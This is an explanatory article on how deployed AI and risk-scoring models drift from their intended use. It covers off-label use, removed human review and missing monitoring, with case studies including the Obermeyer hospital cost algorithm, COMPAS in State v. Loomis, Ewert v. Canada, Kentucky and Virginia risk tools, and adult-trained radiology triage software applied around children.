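# Intended design and real use of deployed AI models: changed purposes, removed human review and missing monitoring

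## What an intended use is and how real use departs from it

The intended use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the use for which its maker designed and tested it. It has four parts: the purpose (what the model estimates or produces), the population (the people or cases it will be used on), the setting (the place, equipment and staff around it) and the decision (what someone does with the output). Use outside those limits is called off-label use, a term from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug for a condition other than the one for which a regulator approved it. Doctors do this routinely, often to the patient's benefit. Off-label use of a model can likewise be harmful, harmless or helpful, and the maker's own tests give little indication of which it will be.

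Much of the testing of AI models happens before release, and the developer, the organisation that builds the model, usually does it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, is often a separate body such as a hospital, court, insurer or welfare office. Deployers have their own caseloads and budgets, and they may use a model for people and decisions that its developer never had in mind. Computer scientists, medical-device regulators and lawmakers have all encountered this problem, and they use overlapping but slightly different terms for it.

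### Where makers write it down

Medical regulation has the most settled practice for defining intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use, and DiMe's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use*, a digital-health guide, compares the two. The intended use is the general purpose of the device or its function. The indications for use are more specific, naming the disease or condition and describing the patients the maker intends the device for.

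Delivery Date AI, radiology software that predicts when a pregnant patient will give birth, has a narrow intended use. According to Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI*, a page on the device's FDA file, the software is for patients up to 36 weeks and six days pregnant who have no reliable due date, because they are unsure of their last period or had no scan in the first trimester. Clinicians should use the result to aid their judgment, alongside the standard methods. The maker must also have performance data from the intended patients under the expected conditions of use. These details cover all four parts of an intended use. A clinic that let the software overrule a good early scan would be using it off label.

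The wording of an intended use has regulatory consequences. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that a device with AI can count as substantially equivalent to one without it if, among other conditions, the two share an intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Outside medicine, a model's intended use is usually stated in its model card, a record of one or two pages released with the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after several cases in which systematic errors were found only once the models were in use. Their template has an "Intended Use" heading with three entries: primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. They modelled the last entry on the warning labels on food and toys, and one of their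 sample warnings rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still uses the same three entries. However, the format does not require anyone to read the card before running the model.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because developers release them for many tasks. Their developers rely on acceptable-use policies, which set out what customers may not do. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observed that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in these policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. A ban made for that reason is not evidence that the developer tested the uses the policy permits, or that customers obey the ban.

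The European Union's AI Act makes all these documents a legal reference point. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material all serve as evidence of what the provider intends, so a claim in a brochure can widen the intended purpose. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, so under this definition an accuracy figure means little to a reader who doesn't know what the system is for.

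The Act also covers predictable departures, which it calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is use that conflicts with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide, criticises this definition for leaving unclear whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention counts. On the plain wording it is the provider's, since the definition of intended purpose refers to the provider. The criticism has more force where a customer repurposes a general tool. In a hypothetical from CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer company screens CVs with it anyway. The customer may then have changed the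 intended purpose and unknowingly taken on a provider's legal duties.

### Three departures

Real use departs most plainly from intended use when a model is applied to a new population or a new decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes fingerprint authentication in India, which its designers developed in controlled conditions and ration shops then used on labourers with worn fingerprints. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of a filter trained to flag toxic comments on public forums such as Reddit, where it performs well. The same filter, unchanged, may flag sarcasm and slang between friends in a private messaging app, or suppress heated but legitimate speech on a political discussion site.

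Another departure is automatic implementation, in which the model's output takes effect without a person examining the case. Human review requires a person with the time to look at each case, the information to judge it and the authority to reject the model's output. An official who must approve hundreds of files a day probably has none of the three, even if formally assigned as the reviewer.

The remaining departure is that nobody measures how people use the system. Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of a system, its users and its effects once it is in operation. Technology companies may already track clicks, retention and task completion. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) accepts that these metrics show whether a system meets the deployer's goals. But they don't show whether it serves the user, for instance by helping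 the user to verify an answer. A company can also know how long people spend with a chatbot without knowing much about what they use it for.

One departure from intended use can easily lead to another. Suppose a housing office buys a model that ranks applications by how likely they are to contain an error, so that clerks open the most doubtful files first. After staff cuts, the office starts refusing every application above a certain score. It now uses the model to decide claims rather than to order work, and no clerk opens the file before a refusal. The clerks' corrections were also the only running count of the model's mistakes, so the office will now hear of errors only from applicants who know how to appeal. Missing monitoring can also come first and let human review lapse, because an office that never counts how often clerks overrule the model will not notice when they stop.

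### Deployment bias and bias in the data

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue that "biased data", a common explanation for a model's failures, is too broad a term to be useful. They give the example of an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates too few women as suitable job candidates tries the same fix, but his model does not improve. His training labels were human ratings of the candidates, used as a proxy for actual qualification, and more ratings from the same source carried the same prejudice.

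Suresh and Guttag distinguished six sources of harm. Three concern the data. Historical bias is present when the data accurately records an unjust world. Representation bias arises when the development population (the cases used to build and test the model) includes too few examples of some part of the use population (the cases the model meets in service). Measurement bias comes from poor proxies, such as using arrests to measure crime. Two more enter later: aggregation bias, when developers fit one model to groups that differ, and evaluation bias, when they test it on unsuitable benchmarks. Deployment bias, the only one that begins after release, is a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. Their example is the criminal risk score (COMPAS is the best known), which forecasts future crime but which courts may use "off-label" to help set the length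 of a sentence.

Their notation makes the difference exact. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for a case with data x, let z be whatever else the decision-maker knows, and let h be the process that turns all this into a decision d:

d = h(f(x), z)

Developers test the model f, but people are subject to the final decision d. The step from prediction to decision, h, depends on institutions and human habits that the developer usually does not control. Deployment bias arises when h does something other than pass on the prediction and so affects the final decision in ways the designers did not expect. More or better training data improves f but does not change h.

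Even a very simple decision rule h affects who the system acts on. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the basic rule as a threshold, where the deployer acts if the predicted score exceeds a number τ and otherwise does not. A deployer who lowers τ from 0.9 to 0.5 starts acting on people who score between those values, without changing the model.

Writers disagree on how much the term "deployment bias" should cover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies it to the case of worn fingerprints. Suresh and Guttag's own scheme would class much of that case as representation bias, which includes a model trained on data from Boston and then used in Indianapolis. Maghool and Ceravolo use a broader label, "use-case bias", for any move beyond the intended domain or population. The narrow meaning is more useful here because the remedies differ. Data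 from the new population may fix a model that is used on unfamiliar people, but it cannot help when someone uses a sound forecast to answer the wrong question.

### Automation bias

A person who reviews each case is the usual safeguard against bad output. The usual weakness of this safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators work on common standards, treats automation bias as a risk of the device as well as a failing of the user. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists automation bias alongside verification fatigue, the gradual loss of clinical knowledge among staff who rely on the software, and under-reliance, where users dismiss correct output.

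The IMDRF draft adds that such risks may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. A trial before release may miss them because its users are new to the tool and know they are being watched. Two years later, users may be in a hurry and may have seen the tool be right several hundred times.

A tool's design can also contribute to automation bias. Maghool and Ceravolo describe a risk tool that shows "high risk" in bold red letters with no confidence level or reasons, which encourages the user to overreact. Automation bias can so turn human review into automatic implementation without anyone having decided on it, with reviewers still signing as the procedure requires, but regardless of the case.

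### Three kinds of drift

Use can also depart from the test conditions without anyone deciding to change anything. Drift is change after release, and it takes three forms.

A model's inputs may change. When a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients grow older, the model receives data unlike what it was trained on. Staff can often detect this by comparing recent inputs with the development data, without knowing whether any prediction was right.

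The relation between inputs and outcomes may change. If a better treatment becomes available, the same blood test result no longer carries the same risk of death. Maghool and Ceravolo give the example of a financial chatbot trained on data from 2020 that still recommends Zoom and Peloton shares in 2025. Detecting this kind of drift requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers, which may take months to establish and may never be known for people the model screened out.

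Finally, people may change how they use the output. IMDRF lists shifts in clinical behaviour and patient management among the causes of drift. For example, nurses might begin to treat a low score on a deterioration alarm as permission to skip a check. The inputs would look normal and the model might stay accurate for some time, so someone has to monitor what the nurses do to detect the change.

### Why a test result does not carry over

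How common a condition is can differ between the test site and the place of use, and that difference alone can ruin a good result. Two figures usually describe a diagnostic model. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone. Neither figure answers the question a doctor or caseworker has in front of them, which is how likely a flagged person is to have the condition. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the prevalence p, the share of people who have the condition at all:

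PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |

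The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. In a specialist clinic where a fifth of patients have the condition, 69% of its flags are right. In general screening, where 2% of people have it, about five flags in six are wrong. To reach 69% there with the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.2%, which means wrongly flagging 8 healthy people instead of 98.

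The arithmetic also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% after the move, but they often fall. Specialist clinics tend to see advanced cases, which are easier to recognise than early ones.

The harm a wrong flag does depends on the decision that follows. If a flag leads to a second test, 98 false alarms may be acceptable in order to find 18 sick people. If it stops a benefit payment, 98 people lose money they were entitled to. An accuracy figure from using flags to order second tests therefore doesn't justify using them to stop payments.

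### A forecast of cost read as a measure of need

American hospitals provide a well-documented example of a gap between prediction and decision. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores from one widely used product, along with its inputs and the patients' later health records. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

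The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, with race left out, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital treated these predictions as a ranking of medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor for consideration.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it failed as a measure of illness, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This difference arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly due to greater barriers to getting care. When Obermeyer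 and colleagues simulated a selection that closed the gap in health, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues themselves stated the manufacturer's defence, which was that care programmes exist partly to save money, cost is easy to measure, and the whole industry predicted it. The product's stated goal was to find patients with complex needs, so this was also not off-label use in the ordinary sense. The gap between what the model predicted and what hospitals had to decide existed from the start, and Suresh and Guttag's term "measurement bias" describes it at least as well as their term "deployment bias".

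Doctors did little to close the gap. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. A random draw among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures do not prove automation bias, but they are poor support for the idea that a doctor in the process will correct the score.

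Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at forecasting spending, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

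The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

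## Risk scores built for prison and probation staff, used by judges

In a Wisconsin criminal case, the presentence report warned against using the defendant's risk score to decide whether he went to prison, but the judge cited the score when sending him there. The difference between what the score predicted and what it was used to decide was visible in this case, whereas in the hospital case nobody outside the manufacturer could see such a difference until researchers compared the scores with medical records.

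### What COMPAS measures

Northpointe, a private company, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a COMPAS assessment uses the person's criminal file and an interview to assess needs and risks. The needs part identifies problems that a programme might address, such as unemployment, poor housing or drug use. The risk part gives three scores from one to ten, for the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently. Criminal history accounts for most of the risk scores.

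The score compares a person with a group of people who have similar records. Even a ten does not give the probability that this person will reoffend. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections acknowledged that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. A judge who takes that score too seriously may add years to a sentence, while the same mistake by a probation officer may lead to some unnecessary appointments.

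The department also expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and Northpointe's guide encouraged them to override it when they did.

### From the probation office to the courtroom

Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk tools. In 2007 the Conference of Chief Justices, made up of the heads of the state courts, committed to sentencing policies backed by research on reoffending. The American Bar Association also urged states to adopt risk tools, partly because low-risk offenders can become more likely to reoffend when placed among high-risk ones. Much of the pressure to use scores in sentencing therefore came from people who wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison.

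Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and the scores were attached to presentence reports, the background documents judges read before sentencing. Other states went further. Kentucky, for example, required judges to consider risk assessment results. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that 28 states used risk tools at sentencing, as did some counties in at least seven more.

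Unlike a supervision plan, however, a sentence is also meant to punish past conduct and deter other people, and a forecast of one person's future offending has little to do with either purpose. Suresh and Guttag call this mismatch deployment bias. The Wisconsin court called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the dismissed shooting charges.

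COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three risks. His presentence report said the scores were for choosing people who would benefit from interventions and for setting conditions of supervision, not for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still offered them as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentence was six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

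Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not a tool for deciding whether to imprison someone, and that a judge could not tell whether it compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. On appeal, Loomis made three arguments based on his right to due process.

He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court answered that he could check the inputs, since his report listed 21 questions with their answers (12 previous arrests, for example), and that he was free to argue that the score was wrong. But a defendant who confirms his number of arrests still can't tell whether the formula gives them the right weight.

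He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but held that considering the score alongside other factors gives the judge more complete information.

Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because of the trade secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. The court held that including sex makes the forecast more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

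The evidence on accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found the general recidivism scale satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. The news organisation ProPublica had just reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than White defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin, which would test the scores against actual reoffending there.

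### The limits and the written cautions

The court upheld the sentence without dissent but restricted how judges could use COMPAS from then on. Judges may use a score to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor on community supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

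These rules are hard to keep apart in practice. When a judge concludes that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the usual alternative is prison. Judges may use a score to help reach that conclusion, so the score also influences the choice of prison, which is how Loomis's judge had used it.

The court also required a written notice in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. Besides listing the limits, the notice tells judges that

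- the company has kept the weighting of factors secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the comparison sample is national, with no validation for Wisconsin, and the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

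Loomis's case gives little reason to expect that such a notice will change what judges do. The judge had the department's warning in the report but still cited the score. The Supreme Court treated the judge's awareness of the warning as a reason to uphold the sentence. It also accepted the judge's later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

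An appeal court has few ways to test a statement like that. The requirement for independent reasons does not help much, because criminal history is both the main input to the score and a standard reason for a longer sentence. Almost any judge who relies on a high score can also cite a long record. The notice also includes no guidance on how far to discount a score, so two judges could read it carefully and still give the same score very different weight.

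Two justices wrote separately about this weakness. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that depends on the judge's private reasoning. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would give an appeal court something to review. Abrahamson also complained that the justices did not understand COMPAS. They had asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

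### Ewert v. Canada and the untested population

As the missing Wisconsin study suggests, a tool can also depart from its intended use when it is applied to a different population. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on such a case in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mainly on people who were not Indigenous, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Prison staff were the intended users and were making the intended kind of decision, so only the population differed.

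Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The majority held that this duty covers test results as well as the facts in a prisoner's file. The service had known of concerns about cultural bias in the tools since 2000 but kept using them without doing the research to settle those concerns. The court therefore declared that the service had broken the law.

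Under the ruling, the prison service could keep using the tools only if it found out whether and how far their accuracy differed for Indigenous prisoners, and it had to change or drop them if the results required it. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because he had not proved that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. That was a lot to ask of him, since the prison service held the data and had not done the study. Two of the nine judges disagreed about the statutory duty, which they read as a duty to keep accurate records.

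Under Loomis, each sentencing judge in Wisconsin receives a notice that the tool lacks local validation and must decide how to take that into account. Under Ewert, by contrast, the Canadian agency that chose the tools must validate them. The Canadian approach seems better suited to the problem, because a judge with one defendant cannot run a validation study.

### Kentucky's bail law

Neither court had data on how judges generally use risk scores. Such data exist for Kentucky and Virginia. In both states, judges commonly used the scores as they each saw fit, with no fixed rule and no test of that use.

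Kentucky has assessed defendants before trial since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes the version in force from March 2011, which added up points for things like missed court dates. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, though they still could.

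Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compares trends before and after the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and that gain shrank as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and offending before trial also increased. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge followed the recommendations only 37% of the time. Wisconsin's corrections department had expected its staff to depart from COMPAS in about a tenth of cases. Most Kentucky judges departed from their recommendations far more often, though they used a different tool for a different decision.

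In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright studied the same law to try to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a forecast. She could attempt this because judges had already been able to see the risk levels before June 2011, and the formula did not change that month. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. She also compared cases just either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. The data covered bail decisions from 2011 to 2013.

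Decisions not to demand money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases, and by about 40% among those near the boundary. Part of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and after allowing for the rest, she attributed an increase of 30–40% near the boundary to the recommendation alone. As a further check, she looked at people facing misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whom judges would almost certainly have recognised as low risk without the score. Lenient decisions rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points.

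Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with whoever wrote the recommendation. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they could also mean that judges took the legislature's wishes seriously.

An earlier version of Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than White defendants with identical scores. Most of the difference arose because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Stevenson had found a similar geographical pattern. A uniform recommendation can therefore widen a racial gap even if each judge treats Black and White defendants alike.

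### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia's tool, unlike COMPAS, was made for sentencing. The state abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a points score to predict a new felony conviction within three years of release. The score came into use statewide in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and whose guidelines called for jail or prison. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, a box was ticked on the cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

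To see whether the tick mattered, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be nearly identical. In their 2019 paper, those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the later version gives the gap in sentence length as about 1.75 months, in a sample of 9,404 people whose average sentence was 10.7 months.

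However, judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of the cases that had one. Some defendants who seemed eligible never received a score, and officials at the commission said this was more likely when the prosecutor had already agreed a sentence in a plea deal. The results therefore depended on prosecutors' discretion as well as judges'.

To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it was introduced. Their sample, described in the appendix, was 64,675 people convicted between 2001 and 2004. The tool did not reduce imprisonment, because people with low scores received shorter sentences, people with high scores received longer ones, and the two effects cancelled out. The commission had built the score for these courts, but only to recommend leniency. It had not planned for judges to treat the lack of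 a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300%, yet after it was introduced, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from the political consequences of leniency, and several judges told them so in interviews. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar.

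The nonviolent tool did not reduce crime either. The 2019 paper found a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions. A stricter test in the appendix, which allows for related outcomes among defendants in the same judicial circuit, gave an estimate of 0.8 points that could easily have been chance. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in imprisonment, racial disparities or reoffending after Virginia revised the tool in 2013, dropping employment and marital status.

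### Whether discretion corrects the score

Defenders of risk scores point out that judges without them are inconsistent too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that judges had often relied on intuition to decide questions such as how long supervision should last. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate how often released defendants of each race would miss court or be arrested again. Differences in that risk explained only a third of the gap between White and Black release rates, and the other two-thirds came from the judges' release decisions. Before they had risk scores, Virginia's judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly.

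Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation suggesting that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. The simulation compares judges with an algorithm acting alone, but courts almost always leave the final decision to a judge. Advice that judges may ignore has had a much smaller effect. According to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, a federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

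Some of these departures may be justified, because the scores are often weak. When a randomly chosen person who reoffended is compared with a randomly chosen person who did not, Virginia's score rates the reoffender as higher risk 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data and reached only 59.1%. They note that the offenders Virginia's tool covers are fairly similar, which makes them hard to rank. Judges may also worry about their own standing if they follow a bad score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial release decisions, is motivated by the concern that scores which misrepresent risk undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

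The clearest case for judicial discretion in Virginia concerns age. Being under 30 added 13 points to the nonviolent score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. Judges have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. They remained so after the tool arrived, diverting many young defendants despite high scores. The tool still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and their relative sentence length by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. Young defendants do reoffend more, so the judges were matching punishment to blame, an aim of sentencing that the score left out, rather than correcting bad forecasts.

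The same freedom also allowed racial disparities. The appendix figures imply that, among defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence before the same judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the tool changed the racial gap statewide. But the gap grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool, partly because those judges were more lenient toward White defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with high scores.

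The final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. A state does not have to accept that trade-off because, as Albright stresses, a forecast and a recommendation are separate choices, and the same forecast can support many recommendations. Virginia could have kept age in the forecast and set a more lenient cut-off for defendants under 23. That would have turned the judges' unwritten practice into a rule that the legislature could debate and researchers could test.

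## Hospital software used on patients it was not tested on

In the Ewert case, Canadian prison staff assessed an Indigenous man with tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners. Hospitals run a similar risk with children, because companies develop most medical AI for adults. Children's hospitals can plan around this, but *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (Sammer, 2022) reported that children's hospitals performed just over a quarter of children's CT scans (detailed X-ray scans taken in slices). The rest took place in hospitals that also treat adults and may choose their software with adults in mind.

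### When a missing flag looks like good news

Triage software examines each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding inside the skull, up the radiologist's reading list. It is supposed to change only the order in which scans are read, because a radiologist still reads every one.

Marla Sammer, a radiologist at Texas Children's Hospital, chairs the American College of Radiology's working group on AI for children. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (August 2022), she counted 193 FDA-cleared tools in the College's catalogue. Six were cleared for children, all for processing or measuring images and none for triage. She had also heard of hospitals that treated both children and adults but ran triage software only on the adults. In at least a couple of instances, staff saw no flag on a child's scan and assumed that the software had checked it and found nothing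 wrong.

The College issued a public warning about triage software and children the same year, and later accounts of the warning differ. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a guide from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a tool that failed to detect a brain haemorrhage in a child. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a concern that triage tools were moving important findings in children down the queue.

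In Sammer's account, the software never examines the child's scan, so the hospital has kept to the intended use, but the child can still come to harm. This differs from off-label use, in which the software examines a child's scan and misses the blood. Training on children's scans might help with that failure.

The British guide describes a case that it first calls hypothetical and later calls an anonymised clinical example, so it is better read as an explanation of how this can happen than as evidence of how often it does. A busy emergency department installs software to move abnormal head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. Adult and child scans go to the same list, where they are hard to tell apart. A radiographer scans a child with a brain haemorrhage and notices the abnormality, but does not alert anyone, assuming that the software will. The software was not designed for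 children and does not prioritise the scan, and the radiologist finds the haemorrhage several hours later.

The radiographer had the right information and would have been free to call the radiologist. Before the hospital installed the software, blood on a scan would have been an obvious reason to do so. The software made the call seem unnecessary for every patient, though it replaced the call only for adults. This resembles automation bias, except that the radiographer relied on an output the software never produced.

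A shared list can also delay a child without anyone making that mistake. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes per scan and a child's scan has six others ahead of it, so the child waits an hour. If the software moves three later adult scans ahead of the child's, the wait becomes an hour and a half, whether or not those three flags were correct. In Hall (2026), *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*, the radiologist Joseph Cavallo warns that hospitals could be "unknowingly deprioritizing" children who have the same urgent condition as flagged adults.

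In the British example, the department kept using the software for adults and began moving every child's head scan to the top of the list. This protects children without any new AI. It would suit a department that scans few children, but in one that scans many, the scans of adults with haemorrhages would wait behind those of healthy children.

### What the label says about age

To find out whether a tool suits children, a doctor can look up its indications for use in the FDA's public database, as the American College of Radiology advises, but the answer is often missing. *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of the indications for AI devices don't specify the patient's age. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, *Safe for kids?* (Kelly, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that suitability for children was unclear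 for 41% of the radiology devices it examined. The College therefore tells hospitals to have the vendor confirm in writing which patients and uses it validated the model for.

The share of devices with a paediatric label varies with the definition. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports that 4.4% are labelled specifically for ages 0 to 17. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* cites an analysis of 876 devices in which 17% were explicitly labelled for use in children.

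Even a paediatric label is weak evidence that a device was tested on children. Laborie and colleagues report that, of 149 AI devices with such a label in 2024, 28 had validation data that included children, 22 had validation data from adults only, and 99 had no information available. The makers of those 99 may have tested on children without publishing it, but a hospital has no way to tell.

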